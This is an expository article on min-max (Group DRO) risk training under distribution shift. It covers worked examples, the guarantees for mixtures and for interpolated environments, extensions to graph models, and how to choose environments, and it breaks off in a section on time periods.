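# Training for the worst environment: min-max risk under distribution shift, and its use in graph models

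## Average risk, worst-environment risk and the idea of an environment

Min-max risk training fits a machine-learning model to data from several sources or periods. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error over all the data. Min-max training divides the data into parts, such as years, hospitals or groups of users, and minimises the error in whichever part has the highest error. The aim is to prepare the model for distribution shift, where new data differ from the training data. The method is usually called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Researchers use it on images, text, tables and graphs, where a graph is a set of objects and the links between them.

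### Loss, risk and the two objectives

A supervised model $f$ receives an input $x$, such as a photograph or a patient's blood values, and returns a prediction of a label $y$. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ gives each prediction a number for how wrong it is. For a quantity this may be the squared error. For a class it may be the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss on examples from a distribution $P$:

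$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

We can't access $P$ directly, so training replaces the expectation with an average over the training examples and picks the model with the lowest average. Most supervised learning uses this method, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). As Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, ERM assumes that the test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

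An environment is a part of the data that arose under one set of conditions and therefore has its own distribution $P_e$. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, give subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as examples. Write $R_e(f)$ for the risk of $f$ in environment $e$, $n_e$ for the number of training examples from $e$, $n$ for the total, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the set of training environments. ERM then solves

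$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \frac{n_e}{n}\,R_e(f),$$

while the min-max objective is

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(f).$$

In both cases the training procedure works with estimates of $R_e$ from the available examples.

Suppose 900 training examples come from hospital A and 100 from hospital B. One model errs on 5 per cent of cases in A and 40 per cent in B, a size-weighted average of 8.5 per cent. Another errs on 10 per cent in A and 12 per cent in B, an average of 10.2 per cent. ERM selects the first model because its average error is lower. The min-max objective selects the second because its highest error at either hospital is 12 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the first.

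ERM's choice here depends on the size weights. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) defines ERM over environments with equal weight on each. Under that definition the averages become 22.5 and 11 per cent, so ERM too would select the model that serves both hospitals. Part of what min-max training gains over size-weighted ERM may therefore come simply from giving small environments more weight. Unlike an average, the maximum does not change when the model improves only in environments other than the worst.

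### A good average over a failing group

Gaps as large as the one at hospital B occur with real data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks with ERM on three datasets and measured accuracy for each group. They defined a group as a combination of a label and an attribute that tends to go with it. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are far more common in the contradictions.

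| Dataset | Smallest group in the training data | Average test accuracy | Test accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On CelebA, where there are only two possible answers, the network did worse on its worst group than a coin toss would. Failures like this barely change the average because the groups are so small. A group that makes up 1.2 per cent of the data, like the smallest one in Waterbirds, can have an error rate of 40 per cent and add less than half a percentage point to the average error.

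The same networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. The failure appeared only on new examples, which complicates any method that works on training risk.

### New proportions and unseen environments

Papers on distribution shift often conflate two test situations that differ greatly in difficulty. In the first, which many authors call subpopulation shift, the test data come from the training environments but in new proportions. If $q_e$ is the new share of environment $e$, the test distribution is the mixture $\sum_e q_e P_e$. In the second, the test data come from an environment with no training examples, such as a hospital that joins the programme later.

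The three datasets in the table belong to the case of new proportions, because each group on which the networks failed was present in the training data. Repairing those failures shows that a method can protect a rare group it was trained on. Zhao states that Group DRO cannot protect a difficult group that is absent from training. He writes the risk for unseen environments as $\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{test}}} R_e(f)$, where some test environments are not among the training ones, and adds that the problem has no solution if $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is large enough to include arbitrary labels. Any claim about unseen environments therefore needs an assumption about how they relate to the training environments.

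*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) reports one test with new proportions of the training environments and one with a largely unseen environment. Both measure perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts a text. The first test used Yelp reviews. A model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32, while ordinary training on a mixture of 10 per cent Yelp and 90 per cent news gave 43. Training on the same mixture against the worst-case mixture of topics recovered 5.5 of those 11 points. The second test used TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not strictly part of the training distribution, and found an improvement of 4 points. This is evidence that some of the benefit carries over to unseen environments, though the test is a mild one because hotel reviews closely resemble Yelp reviews.

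Grouping data by time or place makes the two situations especially easy to confuse. Hu and colleagues suggest such groupings because data from the same time or place are likely to "share the same destiny" when the distribution shifts. Their method assumes that each group's share of the data changes while the distribution within the group stays fixed. This assumption can fail when the groups are years, because next year's data may not be a mixture of data from earlier years.

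### Covariate shift and concept shift

Environments can also differ in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, in the relation between input and label, $P(y\mid x)$, or in both. The joint distribution is the product of the two, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. Under covariate shift, only $P(x)$ changes. A hospital in a retirement town sees older patients than one in a university town, but patients with the same age and blood values have the same chance of heart disease in both places. Under concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes. If doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, a patient with an unchanged reading can receive a different label.

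A flexible enough model could in principle be right in every environment under covariate shift, but under concept shift no single prediction for a given $x$ suits every environment, so the model has to compromise. Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable actually is.

He also gives a toy model that falls between the two cases, in which the input has two features. The sign of $X_{\mathrm{core}}$ determines the label in every environment, while $X_{\mathrm{spur}}$ agrees with the label with a probability $p_e$ that depends on the environment. Given both features, the relation to the label never changes, but for a model that relies on $X_{\mathrm{spur}}$ alone, it changes with $p_e$, as under concept shift. The background in Waterbirds corresponds to $X_{\mathrm{spur}}$. If $p_e$ is high and equal in all training environments, there is no way to tell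 from the data that the feature is unreliable.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges chemical bonds; in a citation network the nodes are papers, and an edge joins a paper to one that it cites. Each node $v$ has features $x_v$, such as the element of an atom or the words of an abstract. A graph neural network (GNN) starts with $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$ and updates the vectors of all nodes in rounds, or layers. In each round it collects the current vectors of a node's neighbours (the "messages"), combines them by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean, and merges the result with the node's own vector through a learned function $\phi$:

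$$h_v^{(k+1)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(k)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_u^{(k)} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\Big).$$

After $K$ rounds the vector of a node depends on everything within $K$ steps of it.

In a graph-level task, each graph has one label, such as whether a molecule is toxic. The network pools the final vectors of all nodes and predicts the label from the result. Each graph is one example, so the definitions above apply directly, and an environment is a set of graphs. In a node-level task, each node has a label, such as a paper's research field, which the network predicts from $h_v^{(K)}$. All the examples may then lie in a single graph. If the environments are publication years, a citation can link a 2020 paper to a 2015 paper, and the prediction for a node in one environment then depends on the features of a node in another. The examples are therefore no longer independent draws from separate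 distributions $P_e$.

### Where the idea came from

The worst-case principle is older than machine learning. In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald published a paper that treated hypothesis testing and estimation as cases of one general decision problem, according to his biography in MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive. The paper defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, which minimise the maximum risk. According to the same biography, scholars disagree about how much John von Neumann's 1928 paper influenced this work. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) covered both rules that minimise an average risk and rules that minimise the maximum risk. These are the two objectives above, with possible states of the world in place of environments.

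Sniedovich writes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that the principle has since played a vital role in many disciplines. One is robust optimisation, which had become a separate field by the 1970s. There, one fixes the set of values an uncertain parameter might take and looks for the decision with the best worst-case outcome over that set. Distributionally robust optimisation treats the data distribution as the uncertain parameter and solves $\min_f \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f)$, where the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions the model might encounter.

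A common choice for $\mathcal{Q}$ is a ball around the training distribution, meaning all $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) stays below some $\delta$. Hu and colleagues proved that for classification under the 0-1 loss, minimizing the worst-case risk over this ball selects the same model as ERM, unless the worst-case risk is already at its maximum of 1. Each distribution in the ball reweights the examples, and the worst one puts as much weight as $\delta$ permits on those with high loss. Since all misclassified examples have the same 0-1 loss, the worst-case risk depends only on how many there are, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

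Their remedy was to multiply the weights of all examples in a user-specified group by the same factor. On the Adult dataset, with the classes as groups, the error under the worst permitted reweighting fell from 30.4 per cent with ERM to 19.1 per cent, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent. The worst-case error fell on seven of the eight datasets in that comparison and stayed level on the other.

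Oren and colleagues also found worst-case training too pessimistic in language modelling. The worst of all sufficiently large subsets of sentences could consist of odd or ungrammatical ones, so they clustered sentences into topics and let only the topic proportions vary, within a limit. Sagawa and colleagues dropped the limit and allowed any mixture of known groups. The worst mixture is then always a single group, so the objective becomes the maximum risk over groups.

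Statisticians reached a similar method through regression. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), who cite Wald for the analogy, choose the linear model that explains the most variance in the group where it explains the least. One of their examples has a response $Y=X_1+\eta X_2$ plus noise, with independent standard normal predictors and a coefficient $\eta$ that varies evenly between −4 and 6. This is the simplest form of concept shift. Least squares on the pooled data gives both predictors the coefficient 1. Its explained variance, which they define as the improvement over always predicting zero, is $2\eta$, which is 12 when $\eta=6$, −8 when $\eta=-4$ and 2 on average. The maximin solution keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$, so its explained variance is 1 for every value of $\eta$.

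They also forecast the euro-dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from 60 predictors. Least squares, trained on over half a million observations, fitted the start of the training period well but then deteriorated, and it did much worse on the test data. The maximin model, with three consecutive blocks of time as groups, performed about as well on the test data as in training. However, this is a single series, and they call the division into blocks rather arbitrary.

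In *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) extended the approach to large datasets by fitting a separate model to each group and replacing the simple average of the results, which gives too much influence to effects that do not persist across the data. Freni and colleagues later showed that this shortcut can fail when the distribution of inputs also differs between environments, because the model with the lowest maximum risk need not be any weighted average of the separate models.

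## Which unseen environments the min-max objective covers

Researchers have proved two guarantees for the min-max objective in unseen environments. One covers every mixture of the training environments, with no further conditions. The other covers environments that lie between the training environments, if the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and, for squared error, the noise is also equal.

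A small example shows where each guarantee ends. A model has to predict a number without any inputs, so training can only choose a constant $c$. The loss is the squared error. In environment A every label is 0, in environment B every label is 10, and the training data contain 900 examples from A and 100 from B. The risks are

$$R_A(c)=c^2,\qquad R_B(c)=(10-c)^2.$$

ERM minimises $0.9\,c^2+0.1\,(10-c)^2$, so it predicts the mean of all the labels, $c=1$, and has a risk of 1 in A and 81 in B. Min-max training minimises the higher of the two risks, which is lowest where they are equal, so it predicts $c=5$ and has a risk of 25 in both environments.

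### Mixtures of the training environments

Write $P_q=\sum_e q_e P_e$ for a mixture of the training environments, with non-negative weights $q_e$ that sum to 1. Mathematicians call the set of all such weight vectors a simplex. With two environments it is a line segment and with three a triangle, and at each corner a single environment has all the weight. The mixture theorem states that for every model $f$

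$$\max_{q}\,R_{P_q}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R_e(f).$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. To draw an example from the mixture, first pick an environment with the probabilities $q_e$ and then draw an example from it. The expected loss is therefore a weighted average of the risks, $R_{P_q}(f)=\sum_e q_e R_e(f)$. For a fixed model this is a linear function of $q$.
2. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst environment.
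3. The corner that gives all the weight to the worst environment is itself a mixture, and its risk equals the worst risk. The maximum is therefore at a corner.

Because the two sides agree for every model, the model that minimises one also minimises the other.

In the example, let $q$ be the share of B. The min-max prediction, 5, has a risk of 25 for every $q$ because its error is the same size in both environments. The ERM prediction, 1, has a risk of $1+80q$. ERM therefore does better on every mixture in which B's share is below 30 per cent, including the training mixture, where its risk is 9. The theorem puts a ceiling on the min-max model's risk, but it doesn't imply that the model is the better choice for every mixture.

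Earlier work on Group DRO had proved the theorem for ordinary risks. Freni and colleagues extended it to regret, which is a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any model in its class could reach under the same distribution. Regret is not linear in $q$, so the proof also uses the fact that a single model for the whole mixture can't do better than a separate best model for each part. The lowest reachable risk in the mixture is thus at least the weighted average of the lowest reachable risks in the parts, and the regret in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the regrets in the parts. The second and third steps then apply as before. In the example, the best constant for a mixture is its mean, $10q$, and the regret of predicting 5 is $(10q-5)^2$, which is 25 at both ends and zero when the shares are equal.

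The theorem extends a guarantee for a few training environments to infinitely many distributions without weakening it, but those distributions are only mixtures of the same environments in new proportions. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes min-max training as a game in which an adversary picks the test distribution after seeing the model. Being able to mix the training environments gives this adversary no advantage over picking one of them.

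Freni and colleagues used the same fact in their simulations to measure the worst risk over all mixtures by drawing fresh samples from the training environments alone. The samples had to be fresh because the theorem concerns true risks, and the highest training risk can be close to zero when the highest true risk is not, as with the networks of Sagawa and colleagues.

### Environments between the training environments

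An unseen environment in which every label is 7 is not a mixture of A and B, because the label 7 occurs in neither. A mixture of 30 per cent A and 70 per cent B also has a mean label of 7, but its labels are all 0 or 10, so the prediction 5 has a risk of 25. In the unseen environment, the prediction 5 has a risk of only $(7-5)^2=4$, while the ERM prediction has a risk of 36.

Freni and colleagues give a result that applies to this case. They write the label as $Y=f^e(X)+\varepsilon$, where the regression function $f^e(x)$ is the expected label for input $x$ in environment $e$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. An unseen environment $e'$ qualifies if its regression function is a convex combination of the training ones, that is, if

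$$f^{e'}(x)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}q_e\,f^e(x)$$

with the same non-negative weights, summing to 1, at every $x$. The inputs must also have the same distribution in all environments, seen and unseen. For squared error the noise must have the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere as well, since noisier labels alone could push the risk above any bound. Under these conditions the risk in the unseen environment is

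$$R_{e'}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_e q_e f^e(X)-f(X)\Big)^2\Big]+\sigma^2.$$

The expression inside the square is linear in $q$, so the risk is convex in $q$. A convex function on a simplex has its maximum at a corner. At each corner, the unseen environment has the regression function of a training environment, so the risk for any $q$ can't exceed the worst training risk. The same bound holds for regret without the condition on noise, as long as the model class contains all the convex combinations.

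The two-mean example satisfies the conditions trivially because it has neither inputs nor noise. In an environment with label $m$, predicting $c$ gives the risk $(m-c)^2$. If the prediction is 5, the risk is at most 25 for every $m$ from 0 to 10.

One of Freni and colleagues' simulations has the same geometry but adds an input, which is uniform between −4 and 4. The regression function is a line with a bend at zero, so two slopes describe each environment. The three training environments have slopes (−0.5, 4), (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1). The lowest achievable worst risk is 16.58, at the slopes (1.25, 2.25). That is halfway between the first two pairs, and the third has no influence on the result. Minimising the pooled risk instead gives the average of all three pairs and a worst risk of 25.29. The min-max solution raises the pooled risk from 12.99 to 13.92, but its bound of 16.58 also holds for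 every unseen environment whose pair of slopes falls inside the triangle of training pairs, if the input distribution and the noise stay the same.

The condition on the inputs is demanding. Suppose patients over 80 make up a tenth of the cases in each of two training hospitals. Their label is 0 in the first hospital and 10 in the second, while everyone else's label is 0 in both. Min-max training predicts 5 for the over-80s and 0 for the rest, with a risk of $0.1\times25=2.5$ in each hospital. If a third hospital has the same labelling rule as the second but only treats patients over 80, the risk there is 25, ten times the bound. The third hospital differs from the second only in its inputs, so covariate shift alone can break the guarantee.

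Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help with this problem. In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) use them to estimate the new distribution of inputs. They then let only the relation between input and label vary, over all mixtures of the training relations, and choose the model that maximises the lowest explained variance. Explained variance, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann define it, is the improvement over always predicting zero. The optimal model is the weighted average of the training environments' regression functions that is closest to zero, as measured by its average squared prediction on the new inputs.

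In the two-mean example, all the weight then goes to A and the model predicts 0, whereas the squared error led to 5. A model that predicts zero can never do worse than zero, and no model can guarantee better when A is among the possible environments. Wang and colleagues make the model less cautious by letting the user restrict the weights. If an expert can rule out any weight on B below one half, the prediction moves from 0 to 5. This narrower set of weights gives a more accurate model as long as it contains the new environment; otherwise the guarantee no longer holds.

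### Environments outside the range

Neither guarantee applies to a label below 0 or above 10. The risks of the two predictions in various environments are as follows.

| Label in the environment | Risk of ERM (predicts 1) | Risk of min-max (predicts 5) | Bound of 25 applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 49 | No |
| 0 (environment A) | 1 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 36 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 (environment B) | 81 | 25 | Yes |
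| 12 | 121 | 49 | No |

At 12, the min-max risk is nearly twice the bound, though still far below ERM's. At −2, min-max training has a higher risk than ERM, because it moved the prediction away from A to reduce the risk on B, and the new environment is on A's side. ERM has the lower risk whenever $(m-1)^2<(m-5)^2$, which is when $m$ is below 3. The bound holds for part of that region, between 0 and 3, so min-max training can meet its guarantee and still do worse than ERM.

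Whether 5 is a sensible choice outside the range depends on which labels one expects there. If unseen labels could lie anywhere from −2 to 12, then 5 still has the lowest worst risk, because it is the midpoint. If they could lie anywhere from −8 to 10, the midpoint is 1, so ERM's prediction has the lowest worst risk. We can't tell from the training data which of these two ranges is right.

In most practical tests, the unseen environment is not guaranteed to be a mixture of the training environments. A Californian county, for instance, may not be a mixture of other counties. Even so, Freni and colleagues' min-max forests had a lower worst error than ordinary forests in four of five tests on held-out counties.

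### Interpolation, extrapolation and repeated deployment

Researchers often claim that ERM can interpolate between environments but can't extrapolate beyond them. Rosenfeld and colleagues set out to give the two words a formal meaning and to test the claim. Interpolation in their paper means any mixture of the training environments. For extrapolation they adopt a definition by Krueger and colleagues (2020). The weights still sum to 1, but each may be negative, down to a limit of $-\alpha$. With $E$ training environments, the worst extrapolated risk of a model is

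$$(1+E\alpha)\max_e R_e(f)-\alpha\sum_e R_e(f)\;=\;\max_e R_e(f)+\alpha\sum_{e'}\Big(\max_e R_e(f)-R_{e'}(f)\Big).$$

The right-hand side rewrites the expression as the worst risk plus a penalty for every environment with a lower risk. With $\alpha=0.2$ in the two-mean example, the ERM prediction scores $81+0.2\times80=97$. The min-max prediction has a risk of 25 in both environments, so it has no penalty and scores 25.

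This kind of extrapolation gives the wrong risk for the unseen label 12. Weights of 1.2 on B and −0.2 on A produce a mean of 12, but the extrapolated risk of predicting 5 is $1.2\times25-0.2\times25=25$, while the real risk at 12 is 49. The two differ because the definition extends the risks beyond their observed range, whereas the new environment changes the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a combination with negative weights need not correspond to any probability distribution.

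In a single round, extrapolation again comes down to a choice among finitely many cases, one for each environment. This doesn't fit the intuition that extrapolation is much harder than interpolation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues study a repeated game instead. In each round $t$ the learner chooses parameters $\beta_t$, an adversary then chooses weights on the environments, and the learner pays the resulting risk $f_t(\beta_t)$. The learner sees the risk function $f_t$ and may change the parameters before the next round. After $T$ rounds the score is the cumulative regret

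$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta).$$

This quantity compares the learner with the best fixed parameters in hindsight over the whole sequence, whereas Freni and colleagues use the regret in a single environment.

For interpolation, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the adversary can force the cumulative regret of any learner to grow at least in proportion to $\log T$, even though the learner knows all the environments in advance. ERM over environments, which always minimises the sum of the risks seen so far, achieves this rate. It is therefore minimax-optimal in the sense that no other strategy can guarantee a slower rate of growth against the worst sequence. The constant in the lower bound depends on how far apart the environments are. For the two-mean example it is about 3.1, and it quadruples if the distance between the means doubles.

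Extrapolation is harder in this game. If the adversary can react to each of the learner's choices, no learner can guarantee that its average regret per round falls to zero. Each environment's risk is a convex function of the parameters with a single lowest point, but extrapolation can subtract one such function from another, and the difference may not be convex or have a lowest point. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' counterexample, the difference falls without limit as the parameter grows, so some distant parameter always looks far better in hindsight.

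A weaker adversary has to fix the whole sequence beforehand. Driving the average regret to zero is then possible but NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is false. The proof turns a good strategy for the game into an approximate solution of a known hard problem, finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Even with unlimited computing time, regret must grow at least like $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the sum of risks before minimising it, reaches that rate if it can use a procedure that minimises non-convex functions. After 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\log T$ is about 9, so the statistical gap is modest compared with the computational one.

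These results are consistent with the example, where ERM has a risk of 81 in B and min-max training has a risk of 25, because ERM weights the environments differently in the game. There it counts each environment once, regardless of how many examples the environment has. After one round with A and one with B, it therefore predicts 5, the same as min-max training, instead of the 1 it predicts in the example.

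The two strategies diverge in later rounds. If B appears in every subsequent round, ERM moves its prediction from 5 to 6.7, 7.5 and then 8, and its losses are 25, 11.1, 6.3 and 4. A learner who stays with 5 has a loss of 25 each time. ERM's advantage thus comes from feedback, so a team that deploys a model once and can't update it doesn't get that advantage. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that if only the worst loss in a single round matters, the min-max parameters are the best choice.

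The result also holds only if the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which is true of the squared error of a constant but not of a neural network's loss. "Optimal" refers only to the rate of growth over many rounds, so optimality matters little for a project with three or four environments.

Their broader objection to min-max training, which doesn't depend on the theorems, is that test environments are rarely adversarial, so a guarantee against the worst case may be too cautious outside safety-critical uses. In the example, whether it is too cautious depends on how often each environment occurs in the future. If nine in ten are like A and the rest like B, predicting 1 gives an average loss of 9 and predicting 5 gives 25. If future labels are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average losses are 24.3 for predicting 1 and 8.3 for predicting 5, so min-max training has the lower average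 risk as well. The objection is therefore strongest when the training proportions are a good guide to the future, which is when few people would worry about distribution shift.

### A ball of distributions around each group

One way to go beyond mixtures is to let each environment change a little as well. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, surround the observed data of every group $g$ with a ball that contains all distributions within a distance $\epsilon_g$. Their uncertainty set consists of these distributions and all mixtures of them. They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is the lowest average cost of moving the examples of one distribution until they match the other. The user decides what it costs to move an example. Each group then has a robust risk,

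$$R_g^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\sup_{P:\,W(P,\hat P_g)\le\epsilon_g}R_P(f),$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the observed distribution of the group. Training minimises the highest robust risk over the groups. The mixture theorem applies here too, with robust risks in place of ordinary ones.

In the two-mean example, let the cost of moving a label be the squared distance and let both balls have a radius of 4. Every label can then move by 2, and the worst risk of predicting 5 is $(5+2)^2=49$. The guarantee now includes the environments at −2 and 12, where the risk is 49. The prediction stays at 5 because the balls extend the range equally on both sides. A radius of 16 around A and none around B would lower it to 3. The prediction here therefore depends on the relative sizes of the balls, which the user has to set before seeing the new environment. In models with many inputs, equal balls can change the solution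 too, because they penalise reliance on inputs where a small change has a large effect on the loss.

Konti and colleagues know of no tractable way to compute the robust risk exactly for neural networks, so they replace the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma$ on distance. For each training example, the algorithm searches for an altered version for which the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost of the alteration is high, then trains on that version. As they point out, the penalty has no direct geometric meaning. A user can therefore no longer state in advance which distributions the trained model should withstand.

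The method was tested on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each of the six groups was a combination of race and income. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural proportions.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
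| ERM | 54.7% ± 1.0 | 8.2% ± 2.2 |
| Group DRO | 69.5% ± 2.7 | 56.1% ± 3.9 |
| Konti and colleagues | 71.5% ± 1.1 | 61.3% ± 6.1 |

The worst-group ranges of the last two methods overlap over the ten runs. The gap was wider when the share of highly educated people in the test data varied from 10 to 90 per cent. Group DRO then reached 40 to 45 per cent in the worst group, and the new method reached 60 to 63 per cent.

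This evidence is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one dataset with an artificial shift, and training included every level of education. The result is also for the best-performing value of the penalty. The best penalty in the main test was very small, $\gamma=10^{-4}$, so the number and size of the search steps probably limit the alterations more than the penalty does. This makes it harder to attribute the gain to a particular uncertainty set.

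### Shifts in directions absent from training

Using a ball assumes that the training distributions are known up to a small error. But the training environments may be compatible with several accounts of how the world works, and these accounts can imply different risks in a new environment. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang worked out what any method could achieve in that situation in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2024).

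The model is linear. In environment $e$, the inputs are $X=A_e+\eta$ and the label is $Y=\beta^{*\top}X+\xi$. The shift $A_e$ varies between environments, while the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ keep the same joint distribution. If the noise terms are correlated, for example because an unmeasured cause affects both the inputs and the label, ordinary least squares gives a biased estimate of $\beta^*$. Shifts can help correct this bias because they show how the label responds when the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the noise.

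That correction works only in directions where the training environments differ. Suppose the inputs are blood pressure and cholesterol, and the training hospitals differ in average blood pressure but not in average cholesterol. The data then determine the coefficient of blood pressure. Cholesterol may predict the label well in every training hospital, but the data can't separate its own effect from that of an unmeasured cause such as diet. Many values of its coefficient fit the data equally well and imply the same risks in every training environment, so min-max training can't determine which is correct either.

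A new hospital with different cholesterol levels brings the uncertainty into the open. Let $b^*$ be the true coefficient in the new direction and $b$ the model's coefficient. A shift of size $s$ moves the label by $sb^*$ and the prediction by $sb$, which adds an error of $s(b^*-b)$. Some limit on $b^*$ is necessary, or the worst error would be infinite. Kostin and colleagues assume that the whole vector $\beta^*$ has length at most $C$. After subtracting the part that the data identify, this leaves some $K$ as the largest possible size of $b^*$. The worst case is a true coefficient of size $K$ with the opposite sign to $b$. If the mean square of the shift is at most $\gamma'$, the additional risk is

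$$\gamma'\,(K+|b|)^2.$$

The full worst-case risk also includes the risk in an unshifted reference environment and a term for shifts in the familiar directions.

No choice of $b$ brings the additional risk below $\gamma'K^2$, so the best achievable risk grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. A model that sets $b$ to zero reaches this minimum but loses whatever cholesterol contributes to prediction in the old hospitals. Kostin and colleagues prove that the optimal model ignores the new direction entirely when $\gamma'$ is above a certain threshold, and uses it in part below that threshold. When $\gamma'$ is zero, shifts occur only in familiar directions. The training data then determine the robust risk, and existing methods are optimal, such as anchor regression, which trains a linear model to withstand stronger versions of the shifts seen in training.

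They checked the theory on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In each of 28 prediction problems, the label was the activity of one gene and the inputs were the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three input genes. In the test data, the share of cells with a different input gene suppressed increased from none to all.

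When the test data contained no unfamiliar suppressions, anchor regression and a related method called DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third of the test cells came from unfamiliar suppressions, both did worse than ordinary least squares, which is ERM for a linear model. The predictor that Kostin and colleagues derived from the worst-case risk did better than all of them, and its lead grew with the share of unfamiliar cells. Protection against the shifts seen in training had made the models worse than ERM under a different shift, as at −2 in the two-mean example.

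The exact formulas depend on the linear model. That model excludes shifts applied directly to the label, so it does not cover the two-mean example. Using the predictor also requires the bound $C$ and some idea of which new directions to expect.

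## How to define the environments

Both guarantees start from a fixed set of training environments, so how the data is divided determines which changes the training can protect against. Dividing the same patient records by hospital, by year or by age gives a different worst case and a different set of mixtures each time. Zhao warns that if the environments are unrelated to the change at deployment, min-max training may optimise the wrong kind of robustness.

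### From the expected change to a cut

The choice takes four steps:

1. Name the change that is likely at deployment.
2. Find a recorded variable that already varies in that way in the training data.
3. Cut the data by this variable.
4. Check that the environments are large enough and differ in the respect that matters.

Suppose a chain of hospitals plans to buy a new brand of scanner. The images will look different, but the patients and their diseases will stay the same. If the records include the scanner model, the data should be divided into environments by that variable. Dividing by hospital works only to the extent that the hospitals own different scanners. If they all own the same model, the chain can't learn how the predictions depend on the scanner from any division of the data, and has to collect images from a second model first.

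Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, describe a similar procedure for building tests. They choose a yes-or-no criterion based on a recorded variable, such as "from 2013 or later", and keep only the test examples that meet it. They may also remove such examples from the training data. This single split is enough for a test, but min-max training needs at least two training environments, so one has to divide the remaining training examples further.

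The variable that defines the environments must be available during training, but the model doesn't need it to make predictions. For graphs, it may be a molecule's scaffold (its core structure) or a node's number of links.

An experiment by Madras and Zemel shows how much it helps to divide the data into environments that match the expected distribution shift. They used COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs labeled for both objects and backgrounds, and trained models to detect whether an object such as a cow is present. For each of 12 objects, they found a context that often accompanies it, such as grass for cows, and formed four environments from the combinations of object and context, each present or absent. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the object above a random image without it.

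On images with an unusual context of this kind, such as cows on pavement, Group DRO raised the average AUC from ERM's 0.865 to 0.911. On images whose captions indicated that the whole scene was unusual, it raised the average only from 0.826 to 0.849. The presence or absence of grass captures the first kind of shift well but the second only in part.

How the data was divided into environments also mattered more than the training method. Training on an ordinary average that gave rare environments more weight, without any maximum, reached 0.905 and 0.849 on the two tests. Giving rare labels more weight, without using the context, reached only 0.870 and 0.830.

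### Time periods

FMoW-WILDS is a collection of satellite images labeled by land use, and its test set contains images from 2013 onwards. The obvious way to divide the earlier images into environments is by year, but whether that is right depends on how the data change over time.

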